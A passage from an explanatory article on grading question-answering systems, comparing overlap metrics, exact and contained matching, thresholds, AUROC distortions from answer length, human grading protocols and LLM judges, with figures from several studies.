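Every metric improved, most by a wide margin. This is good evidence that length mismatch caused a large share of the errors, since the references and human grades stayed the same.

On shortened TriviaQA answers, ROUGE-L was 26 points less accurate than exact match, which is odd. Identical texts always score 1 on ROUGE-L, so it should accept every correct answer that exact match accepts. It could still lose accuracy by accepting more wrong answers, but TriviaQA had too few of them to explain the gap. The study may have scored the two metrics against different reference answers. The METEOR figures may also be fragile. If the study used the NLTK version, a one-word match scored exactly 0.50 and only just passed.

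As Rahnamoun and Shamsfard point out, shortening may not help when a correct answer doesn't contain the reference, and most correct answers in their data did. The extraction model can also remove words that matter. If it reduces "It wasn't Argentina" to "Argentina", or "either 1812 or 1813" to "1813", the metric will accept an answer that a grader would reject.

### Larger tests with and without a length mismatch

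Two more recent studies show how much a metric's performance depends on the lengths of the texts. For *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected 3,000 answers from five language models to questions from five datasets, including a medical one. Three people graded each answer. The references were mostly short, while the models gave long, explanatory answers. With a threshold of 0.5, ROUGE-L matched the graders' judgments on only 28.6% of the answers.

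ROUGE-L did so badly because it rejected nearly every answer, while the graders had accepted roughly 73% of them (a share calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 figures). A program that marked every answer correct would have done much better. ROUGE-L's verdicts had a correlation of 0.06 with the graders'. BERTScore had an accuracy of 48.8% and a correlation of 0.25, but these figures are less certain because the paper reports almost identical ones for a quite different metric.

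The metrics given the question as well as the two answers did much better. BEM agreed with the graders on 82.3% of the answers. The best result, 84.5%, came from combining contained matching with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, studied questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs by one artist that received a particular nomination. Here the models' list items were usually about as short as the reference items. A program paired each item with the reference item it overlapped most, and people graded 3,313 items as correct or incorrect. Counting an item correct when its ROUGE-1 score was at least 0.5 agreed with the graders 89.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. An LLM judge did only slightly better, with 92.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.79.

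Although the two studies used the same threshold and closely related versions of ROUGE, one found almost no agreement beyond chance and the other found strong agreement. Most of the ListQA items were incorrect, which makes high agreement easier to reach, but kappa corrects for this. The main differences are that the ListQA texts were similar in length and that, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran note, names, dates, numbers and titles are rarely paraphrased. When they paired the items using cosine similarity instead of ROUGE-1, the final scores barely changed.

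Even in short answers, a shared filler word, such as the "in" of "in 1812" and "in 1813", can let a wrong answer pass. ROUGE is most reliable when the answers contain little besides the words that matter, but exact matching is then nearly as good and much easier to interpret.

### When to use exact or contained matching

Exact match is much more trustworthy when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. After shortening the candidates, Rahnamoun and Shamsfard accepted every answer that passed exact match or BLEU. This settled 40.4% of the Natural Questions answers with 99% accuracy and 65.7% of the TriviaQA answers with 100% accuracy. The 55% figure from Bulian and colleagues shows the problem with rejections. A sensible procedure is therefore to accept exact matches automatically and grade the rest by another method.

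How many answers remain depends mainly on how the system writes. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, graded 1,288 answers from eight language models, with references that were mostly names, places and numbers. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with the human grades, and F1 with a threshold of 0.5 had 0.40. For one of the larger models, no answer matched its reference exactly. Often the reference was a plain number like "93.5" and the model had added a percent sign or a unit such as "years".

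Contained matching accepts these answers, as well as a correct name or date inside a long sentence. It is usually the better choice when systems reply in sentences and the reference is a name, a date or a number that people write in only one way. The program should match whole words, since "man" occurs in "woman" and "8" occurs in "18". Converting dates, numbers and units to a standard form first would also match pairs like "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m".

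When a name has several forms, developers can add the alternatives as extra references. Bulian and colleagues scored one SQuAD system with a single reference per question, and its average F1 was 73.3. With all the available references, about three per question, the average rose to 80.8, much closer to the human figure of 83.3.

Questions with a closed set of answers are even simpler to grade. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, *QuAnTS* (2025), a dataset of questions about time series, uses a program to match each reply to one of the permitted options and then computes accuracy. A reply that the program can't match unambiguously counts as wrong. This rule is strict but clear, and developers can reduce the number of unmatched replies by asking the system to begin with its choice.

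Contained matching fails when a correct answer expresses the reference in other words. In an example from Balamurali and Cheng, the question was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the reference was "yes". The model replied that both were American and of the same nationality, without using the word "yes". Like ROUGE recall, contained matching also accepts "not 1813" or a list of guesses. It is a poor choice for questions that ask why or how, because no list of references can cover all the ways to word a good explanation.

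## From score to verdict: thresholds and distorted comparisons

ROUGE, METEOR and cosine similarity return a number, so marking an answer right or wrong requires a threshold. In the test by Balamurali and Cheng, for example, ROUGE-L had very low accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold would have changed that figure. A badly chosen threshold can also make one system look much better than another when the two are equally accurate.

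### Thresholds in use

Santilli and colleagues listed the thresholds used in published tests of uncertainty methods, which estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Four papers used ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5, and two tried values from 0.1 to 1. One of the four also used cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.9. A 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues used SQuAD's F1 with a threshold of 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* cites that paper for its own threshold of 0.3 but applies it to ROUGE-L.

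Santilli and colleagues tested how well such thresholds work by comparing them with their four human graders. Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model, answered 150 questions from each of three datasets in "a single brief but complete sentence", for 450 answers in total. The table gives the average kappa between each automatic grader and the four people.

| Grader and threshold | All answers | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | NQ-Open |
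|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Cosine similarity, 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Cosine similarity, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore, 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L recall, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| LLM judge | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The two strictest thresholds, 0.5 for ROUGE-L and 0.9 for cosine similarity, were useless here because they gave nearly every answer the same label. Because of the length ceiling, an answer can reach a ROUGE-L score of 0.5 only if it is at most three times as long as the reference. Few full sentences are that short when the reference is a name or a date. With a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.1, an answer can be up to 19 times as long as the reference, so one shared word is often enough to pass.

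The best threshold also depended on the dataset. ROUGE-L did better at 0.1 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open but at 0.3 on SimpleQA. This is probably because SimpleQA's questions are hard and a small model gets most of them wrong, so a low threshold mainly accepts wrong answers that happen to share a word with the reference. A threshold tuned on NQ-Open would give a kappa of about 0.1 on SimpleQA.

Tuning the threshold doesn't always help much. BERTScore agreed best with the human graders at a threshold of 0.8, and kappa was still only 0.15.

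*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reports better results for ROUGE-L. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 was one of the three best automatic graders, along with two LLM judges. With a threshold of 0.3, it was mediocre. So ROUGE-L can grade short factual answers decently if the threshold is right, but finding the right one takes human grades, which most researchers don't collect. The paper also surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026. Of the 61 that used an automatic grader, only 14 compared it with human judgement. Nineteen papers used overlap metrics and 11 used semantic similarity.

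### Terse and wordy systems

Even a carefully tuned threshold can fail when systems write in different styles. Suppose the question is "What is the highest mountain in Africa?" and the reference answer is "Mount Kilimanjaro".

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Kilimanjaro | yes | 1.00 |
| Mount Kenya | no | 0.50 |
| The highest mountain in Africa is Mount Kilimanjaro | yes | 0.40 |
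| The highest mountain in Africa is Mount Kenya | no | 0.20 |

A threshold of 0.3 grades both long answers correctly, and a threshold of 0.6 grades both short answers correctly. No single threshold grades all four correctly, because the short wrong answer scores higher than the long right one.

Suppose one system always replies with a name and another always replies with a sentence, and each is right on half of a set of questions like this one. With a threshold of 0.3, the terse system's measured accuracy is 100% and the wordy system's is 50%. With 0.6, they are 50% and 0%. At both thresholds, the terse system appears 50 points better, although the two are equally accurate. With 0.5, the most common choice, the result depends on whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a pass. If it does, the terse system gets 100% and the wordy one gets 0%.

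A separate threshold for each system would solve the problem in this example, but it would require human-graded answers from every system. It also wouldn't work for a system that sometimes replies with a name and sometimes with a sentence.

### AUROC

Uncertainty methods raise a similar problem because they also produce a continuous score. Researchers mostly avoid setting a threshold on that score by using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

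Calculating AUROC still requires labelling each answer as correct or incorrect, so the grader's threshold affects the result. The table compares a perfect detector with a method that only counts words, using both to estimate uncertainty for the four answers about Kilimanjaro.

| Answer | Correct? | Passes ROUGE-L at 0.5? | Perfect detector | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Kilimanjaro | yes | yes | 0.1 | 2 |
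| Mount Kenya | no | yes | 0.9 | 2 |
| The highest … Mount Kilimanjaro | yes | no | 0.1 | 8 |
| The highest … Mount Kenya | no | no | 0.9 | 8 |

With the true labels, the perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The word count ranks one pair of correct and incorrect answers the right way round, ranks one the wrong way round and ties on two, so its AUROC is 0.5. ROUGE-L labels both short answers correct and both sentences incorrect. With those labels, the word count's AUROC rises to 1 and the perfect detector's falls to 0.5.

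### Errors that share a cause

Santilli and colleagues argue that published comparisons of uncertainty methods suffer from this kind of distortion. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers calculate AUROC with labels from an automatic grader, and some of those labels are wrong.
2. If the wrong labels have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores, every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the ranking of the methods stays the same apart from chance variation.
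3. If the wrong labels are related to the uncertainty scores, some methods gain and others lose, so the ranking can change.
4. The grader doesn't use the uncertainty score, and the method generally doesn't use the grade. Any relation between them must therefore come from something in the question or answer that affects both.
5. Answer length affects both. ROUGE-L F1 fails long answers, and several uncertainty methods give long answers higher uncertainty.
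6. ROUGE-L therefore favours those methods, whether or not they are good at spotting wrong answers.

The second step can be made exact. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. If errors are independent of the uncertainty scores among correct answers, and also among incorrect ones, the formula in the paper simplifies to:

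measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5)

The factor a + b − 1 depends only on the grader, so it is the same for every method. If a and b are both 0.9, true values of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.82 and 0.74. The order stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1. Santilli and colleagues call this estimate "noisy but unbiased". That is a fair description of the ranking but not of the values, which all move towards 0.5.

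Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. If each label is flipped at random with probability p, their formula is A(1 − 2p) + p, which matches the one above when half the answers are correct.

In the third step, a method's measured AUROC is too high if the grader tends to pass wrong answers that the method is confident about, or to fail correct answers that the method is uncertain about. The opposite pattern makes it too low.

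Negative sequence probability, a simple uncertainty method, illustrates the fifth step. It multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer and reverses the sign. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and an eight-token answer has 0.43, so the longer answer looks much less certain even though the token probabilities are the same.

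Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, could be a shared cause, because they may raise a model's uncertainty and also make an answer less likely to match the reference. The argument seems sound so far, but how much it matters in practice depends on how strongly length affects real graders and methods.

### What happened to the rankings

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on answers from four language models (Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B) to questions from four datasets. They graded the answers in seven ways: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, SQuAD's F1, BERTScore, cosine similarity, an LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller network trained to check whether two texts agree. They also included two baselines that used only the answer's length, in tokens or in characters.

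The ranking of the methods depended on the grader. The length baselines were competitive under most of the overlap and embedding metrics but came last under the LLM judge and AlignScore. Rankings were more stable across the three graders that agreed best with people: AlignScore, the LLM judge and ROUGE-L recall.

The paper shows AUROC values only in a chart but also gives Spearman correlations. In the table, a positive figure in the last two columns means a method tended to assign higher confidence to answers that the grader passed. A negative figure in the length column means it tended to assign lower confidence to long answers. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Perplexity is like negative sequence probability but averages over the tokens, so an answer isn't rated less certain just because it is long.

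| Method | Length | ROUGE-L at 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L's labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probe trained on the judge's labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

ROUGE-L's verdicts had a correlation of −0.6 with answer length, compared with about 0 for the judge's. As expected, the two methods that assigned the least confidence to long answers looked good under ROUGE-L and poor under the judge. Perplexity assigned slightly more confidence to long answers, and it looked worse than guessing under ROUGE-L.

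The two probes are a particularly clear case because they differ only in their training labels. The one trained on ROUGE-L's labels had mostly learned to detect long answers. The score of 0.4 may make the other probe look better than it is. The same judge supplied its training labels and graded it, so the probe could have learned some of the judge's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn about a similar risk when one language model serves as both the judge and part of an uncertainty method.

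The human grades cover answers from only one of the four models, and the test covers only questions with a single short answer. Still, the evidence that ROUGE-L distorted these comparisons is strong, because the distortions go in the direction expected from answer length.

### Hallucination detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* found similar distortions in tests of hallucination detectors, uncertainty methods that aim to flag false answers. The researchers calculated each detector's AUROC twice, once using labels from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using labels from an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini. The table shows some results for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, without sample questions in the prompt. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Eigenscore and eRank are calculated from the model's internal activations.

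| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L's labels | AUROC with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length beat every detector when ROUGE-L supplied the labels, and semantic entropy was the worst of these five, though it was the best under the judge's labels. The high figure for answer length is close to circular, because it mostly reflects whether an answer was short enough for ROUGE-L to pass. ROUGE-L passed only 7.8% of these answers, and with references of a few words it could hardly pass a long one.

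The paper reports perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower value. Dividing by the higher value, as most readers would expect, gives 31%. The paper isn't consistent about this, and gives eRank's average fall for Llama 3.1 8B as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. Since guessing gives 0.5, it might be better to compare the advantage over guessing, which fell from 0.352 to 0.084, or by 76%.

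The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong. Every detector's average AUROC fell for Mistral, but three of the six averages rose for Llama, one from 0.547 to 0.617. Mistral's accuracy differed much more between the two graders than Llama's did, so switching graders may have changed more of its labels.

Answer length does contain some information about correctness. When the prompt included sample questions and answers, Mistral's average answer length over ten attempts predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. Length baselines came last in the test by Santilli and colleagues, but their prompts asked for a complete sentence, while those in *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers that were as brief as possible. A model may be more likely to follow an instruction to be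 brief when it can answer the question correctly.

Another experiment in *The Illusion of Progress* supports this explanation. When the prompt asked for brevity, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones (65.7 against 29.5). When it asked for detail instead, the averages were 197.1 and 196.9, so length no longer distinguished wrong answers from correct ones. Accuracy also fell, from 69.7% to 60.4%. The paper gives no firm explanation for this fall. Its main text calls length a contributing cause of hallucination, while an appendix denies that it is a direct cause.

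### Repeating the answer

The researchers then repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding any facts.

| Dataset | Original answer | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The figures are AUROC values, and they rose every time. Repetition can't make a correct answer wrong, but it can change ROUGE-L's label. If the reference is one word, a three-word answer that contains it scores 0.50. Repeated once, that answer scores 0.29 and fails at a threshold of 0.3. A one-word answer that matches the reference still scores 0.33 after four repetitions and passes. The labels therefore depend even more on the original length, which makes a detector that responds to length look better.

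The result is striking, but the experiment has gaps. The paper doesn't name the detector. The detector's starting values on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's, but on SQuAD it started at 0.842, while perplexity's value was 0.516. The paper also doesn't report results for the repeated answers when the judge labels them, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from changed labels and how much from changes in the detector's scores.

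### The human check

All of this assumes that the LLM judge was more accurate than ROUGE-L. To check, the researchers had three people grade 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Agreement with the human grades was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the judge.

The paper also reports precision and recall for spotting wrong answers. Recall was 0.957 for both graders, while precision was 0.401 for ROUGE-L and 0.736 for the judge. Together with the agreement figures, which behave like Cohen's kappa, these numbers fit the following counts:

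| Grader | Wrong answers flagged (of 70) | Correct answers flagged (of 130) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 | 48.5% |
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 | 86.5% |

ROUGE-L caught nearly all the wrong answers but also failed 100 of the 130 correct ones. The paper correctly describes this as high recall and low precision in one paragraph, but in the next it refers to ROUGE's "high precision" and says the metric misses many critical errors. The discussion also says that overlap metrics consistently reward fluent but incorrect answers, although ROUGE-L passed only three wrong answers in this sample.

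The sample also exaggerates the difference between the graders. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, and whenever two graders give opposite verdicts, one must be wrong. The two did agree on at least 64 answers, since each flagged 67 of the 70 wrong ones, although an appendix suggests that the whole sample consisted of disagreements. Even so, disagreements were probably much more common than in a random sample, so 0.142 is a poor estimate of how well ROUGE-L agrees with people in general. The check is better evidence that the judge was usually right when the two disagreed.

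### ROUGE against the alternatives

ROUGE still matched the judge's labels better than BERTScore or BLEU did. This comparison also used AUROC, averaged over three datasets. Here, AUROC is the probability that a metric gives a higher score to an answer the judge accepted than to one the judge rejected.

| Metric | Llama, no examples | Llama, with examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, with examples |
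|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

Although ROUGE's verdicts on Mistral's answers were very poor, its AUROC of 0.825 suggests that much of the trouble came from the threshold. ROUGE ranked this one model's answers to one dataset fairly well, but 0.3 was the wrong cutoff.

The examples are the five sample questions in the prompt. For most detectors, they also narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels. Perplexity's fall for Mistral on NQ-Open shrank from 0.268 to 0.172, and eRank's average fall for Llama shrank from 0.127 to 0.029. But for one detector, length-normalised entropy, Mistral's average gap widened from 0.046 to 0.095. Adding examples takes little effort and is usually worth doing, but it doesn't make a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 a safe basis for comparing detectors.

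### Choosing a grader for a comparison

When graders rank methods differently, researchers can also choose the grader that suits them. To measure how much this could help, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 uncertainty methods finished in the top three, first using the average over several LLM judges and then using the most favourable grader for each method. Perplexity's share of top-three finishes rose from 12.5% to 44.4%, and answer length's rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. This doesn't show that anyone has chosen a grader this way on purpose, but a researcher who tries a few thresholds and keeps the one that gives sensible-looking results could get much the same effect.

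They recommend calculating AUROC separately with several LLM judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, but averaging won't remove a bias that all the judges share.

Grading errors also tend to do the most harm to the best methods. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty methods with human labels and then with automatic ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the best method under human labels was asking the model how confident it was, which had an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC was on average 0.11 lower under the better automatic graders and 0.22 lower under mediocre ones, where its average rank was 4.3 out of 7. The worst method's AUROC fell by only 0.07 under the better graders and 0.05 under the mediocre ones.

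Random errors would explain part of this, since they move every AUROC towards 0.5 and lower the best method's AUROC the most. But they wouldn't normally move that method from first place to fourth, which suggests that the errors are related to the uncertainty scores. Each combination of model and dataset had only about 100 human-graded answers, though, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

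A grader's overall accuracy only roughly predicted whether it ranked the methods correctly. Even among graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 against human labels, agreement with the human ranking varied considerably. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend having humans grade a sample of answers from the methods being compared, then checking whether the automatic grader ranks the methods similarly.

Answer length is a useful baseline in any such comparison, and it is easy to calculate. If it does about as well as the elaborate methods under ROUGE-L but much worse under a grader that doesn't depend on length, ROUGE-L's ranking probably reflects length too.

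## Human grading: what it adds, what it costs and where it errs

Researchers test ROUGE, METEOR and cosine similarity against human grades, so errors in the human grades can make a metric look better or worse than it is. Human graders can judge things these metrics don't measure, but they are slow, disagree with each other, and sometimes reward length.

### What a grader can use

Suppose a question asks for Marie Curie's place and year of birth, and the reference answer is "Warsaw, 1867".

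| Answer | What a grader would notice | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | correct, but the year is missing | 0.67 |
| Warsaw, 1876 | the year is wrong | 0.50 |
| Warsaw, in 1867, then part of the Russian Empire | complete, with a true addition | 0.36 |

The best answer has the lowest score. A grader knows from the question that the answer needs a year, and can tell a missing year from a false one. The grader may also know, or look up, that Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire in 1867, a fact the reference doesn't mention.

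Outside knowledge matters because references are often incomplete or out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, used a dataset that labels each answer correct or incorrect according to whether it agrees with its references. Two people graded 400 of the answers, seeing only the question and the answer and checking the facts themselves. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

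### A test in Portuguese

*The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) compared metrics with human ratings on 50 questions from Pirá, a Portuguese dataset about oceans, the Brazilian coast and climate change. The researchers asked four language models to answer each question from a supporting text in at most one short sentence. Three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

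The Spearman correlation with human correctness was 0.04 for ROUGE-L, 0.04 for METEOR and 0.03 for BERTScore's F1. The other ROUGE and BERTScore variants were between −0.01 and 0.07. The metrics and the graders also disagreed about which model was best:

| Model | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore F1 | Human correctness | Human completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-3 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 4.74 | 4.70 |
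| DeepSeek | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 4.71 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 4.57 | 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 4.46 | 4.14 |

People preferred Sabiá-3, a model developed for Portuguese, on all four scales, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore ranked it last and GPT-4o first. METEOR ranked GPT-4o last, perhaps because its emphasis on recall favors longer answers.

Junqueira and Moreira conclude that an answer's overlap with the reference is almost useless for predicting whether people will judge the answer correct, but their data don't support so strong a claim.

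### Why the correlations may be too low

The main problem is restricted range. The average correctness rating was 4.63 out of 5, so there were few wrong answers for a metric to detect. If a metric has a correlation of r with quality in a mixed set of answers, its correlation in a narrower set is roughly:

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here u is the spread of quality in the narrower set divided by the spread in the mixed one. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.22. (The value of u is only an illustration.)

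Disagreement between graders lowers the observed correlation further. Junqueira and Moreira found agreement between 0.13 and 0.50 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. If we treat this kappa, k, as the reliability of one grader, the average of three graders has a reliability of 3k / (1 + 2k), or between 0.31 and 0.75. Multiplying the correlation of 0.22 by the square root of that reliability lowers it to between 0.12 and 0.19.

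With 200 answers, a measured correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.18. So a metric with a respectable correlation of 0.5 on a mixed set of answers could have produced a similar result.

The completeness ratings are better evidence against the metrics because they varied more. Their correlation with ROUGE-L was 0.01 and with METEOR 0.11. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the same ratings, which shows that an automated grader could partly detect the differences in completeness.

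The graders' preference for Sabiá-3 may also partly reflect the length of its answers. In one example, it used 25 words to say that safety equipment inside the blowout preventer is the way to avoid unwanted flow during offshore drilling. GPT-4o named the same equipment in 10 words, and most of Sabiá-3's extra words seem to restate the question. The prompt asked for brevity, but none of the four scales measured it, so a long answer could gain marks for completeness and lose none for ignoring the instruction. Sabiá-3 led DeepSeek by 0.33 on completeness but only 0.03 on correctness.

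I'd treat the study as good evidence that these metrics can't rank mostly correct answers the way people do, but as much weaker evidence about whether they can separate right answers from wrong ones.

### What agreement figures can hide

Careful graders can still get a low kappa. Suppose two people rate the same 100 answers, and each gives 90 of them a 5 and the other 10 a 4, but they never give a 4 to the same answer. They agree on 80 answers and differ by one point on the other 20. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11.

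*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of −0.11 for a rating scale on which 78.6% of ratings matched exactly and all were within one point. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with ratings of voice assistants. The large share of high ratings may also have lowered kappa in the Portuguese study. Researchers should therefore report raw agreement and the distribution of grades alongside kappa.

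Disagreement between people can also make an automatic grader look better than it is. If two people give opposite right-or-wrong verdicts, a coin toss will always agree with one of them, so it agrees with people more than they agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a task where five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole dataset, the agreement coefficient was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority verdict and a language model's, so the model seemed as good as a person. But on the pairs where all five people agreed, the model contradicted them 11% of the time.

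They recommend reporting results separately for items people agree on and items they disagree on. Human agreement is perfect in the first group by definition, so the useful figure there is the model's error rate, not the gap between the two coefficients.

### A sound protocol

Researchers should write down what counts as correct before grading starts and test the rules on a small sample. The rules should say whether graders are judging the facts or agreement with the reference, which can give quite different results. They should also cover partial answers, refusals and extra claims. Junqueira and Moreira defined their four scales but not the points between 1 and 5, which they list as a limitation because one person's 3 may be another's 4. For short factual answers, "correct", "incorrect" and "can't tell" are usually enough.

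Correctness and completeness need separate scales. "Warsaw" is correct but half complete, so a single grade would depend on how each grader weighs the two. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts in seven fields to choose the better of two long answers. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The researchers attributed the disagreement to experts valuing different qualities, and argued against using one overall score.

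The same study suggests that experts are worth paying for when accuracy and completeness matter. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers relied more on conciseness and specific detail. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different questions. Still, it makes sense that people without subject knowledge would rely on qualities they can judge without it.

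Experts may prefer longer answers too. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts' choice in 68% of pairs, compared with 58% for ROUGE and 57% for BERTScore. But the longer answers may often have been better.

Non-experts can grade well if they have the right material. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors graded answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant documents, and reached a kappa of 0.88.

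Graders shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, and should see the answers in random order. Neither human graders nor language models should see irrelevant details about the writer. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, gave ChatGPT the same child's essay twice and changed one word in the prompt. The essay got 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the child as White and 0 when it described the child as Black. A single pair of replies could differ by chance, but leaving out the detail has no downside.

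At least two people should independently grade each answer, or a random sample of the answers if money is short. Feng and colleagues' two graders agreed with a kappa of 0.74, and a third person settled 44 disagreements among the 400 answers. Using only one grader would not have revealed that about one answer in nine was disputable.

Published studies often leave out details of their human evaluation. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers on longer generated texts for 20 such details, and more than half of the papers reported seven or fewer. About half reported the instructions given to graders, 46% reported agreement between graders, and none calculated in advance how many answers they needed to grade. The median number of graders, where reported, was three. Reporting errors are also easy to make. The paragraph that Mei and colleagues offer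 other researchers as a model gives their own agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while their methods section gives 81%.

Cost is the main obstacle to human grading. Xu and colleagues paid experts $3.25 per question, and each question took them 15 to 30 minutes. At that rate, two judgements on each of 10,000 questions would cost $65,000. Short factual answers take much less time to grade, but grading every answer from every new version of a system is still impractical.

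### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a compromise between a human grader and a metric. It can use the question and recognise a paraphrase, and it costs far less than a human grader. LLM judges agreed with people much better than ROUGE-L did, both in the human checks by Santilli and colleagues and in those in *The Illusion of Progress*.

Model judges do best when the answer is short and they have a reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared several models with human graders on 800 answers from each of two datasets. Recent large models agreed with a person about as closely as two people agreed with each other. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with two human graders on 400 short answers and found a kappa of at least 0.93 for every pair of graders.

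Agreement is often lower when the judge has to apply a rubric or a scale. *BLUEX v2* (2026) found a kappa of 0.82 between two people grading open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, but only 0.64 to 0.69 between the judge and each person. Most of the judge's errors were too lenient. Agreement can be low even with a newer model. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average for correctness was 1.44 and the human average was 1.24, with a kappa of 0.14.

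The judge in the Portuguese study, GPT-4o, was also lenient. Junqueira and Moreira give its average correctness rating as 4.93 (their figures for the individual models imply 4.97), compared with 4.63 from people. It gave every answer a 5 for clarity. One question asked where a well was, and the reference answer was Mossoró, in Brazil. A model replied that the text didn't specify the location. People gave this reply low marks, but the judge gave it full marks on every scale. The judge had the supporting text but not the reference answer, which might have helped it catch the error.

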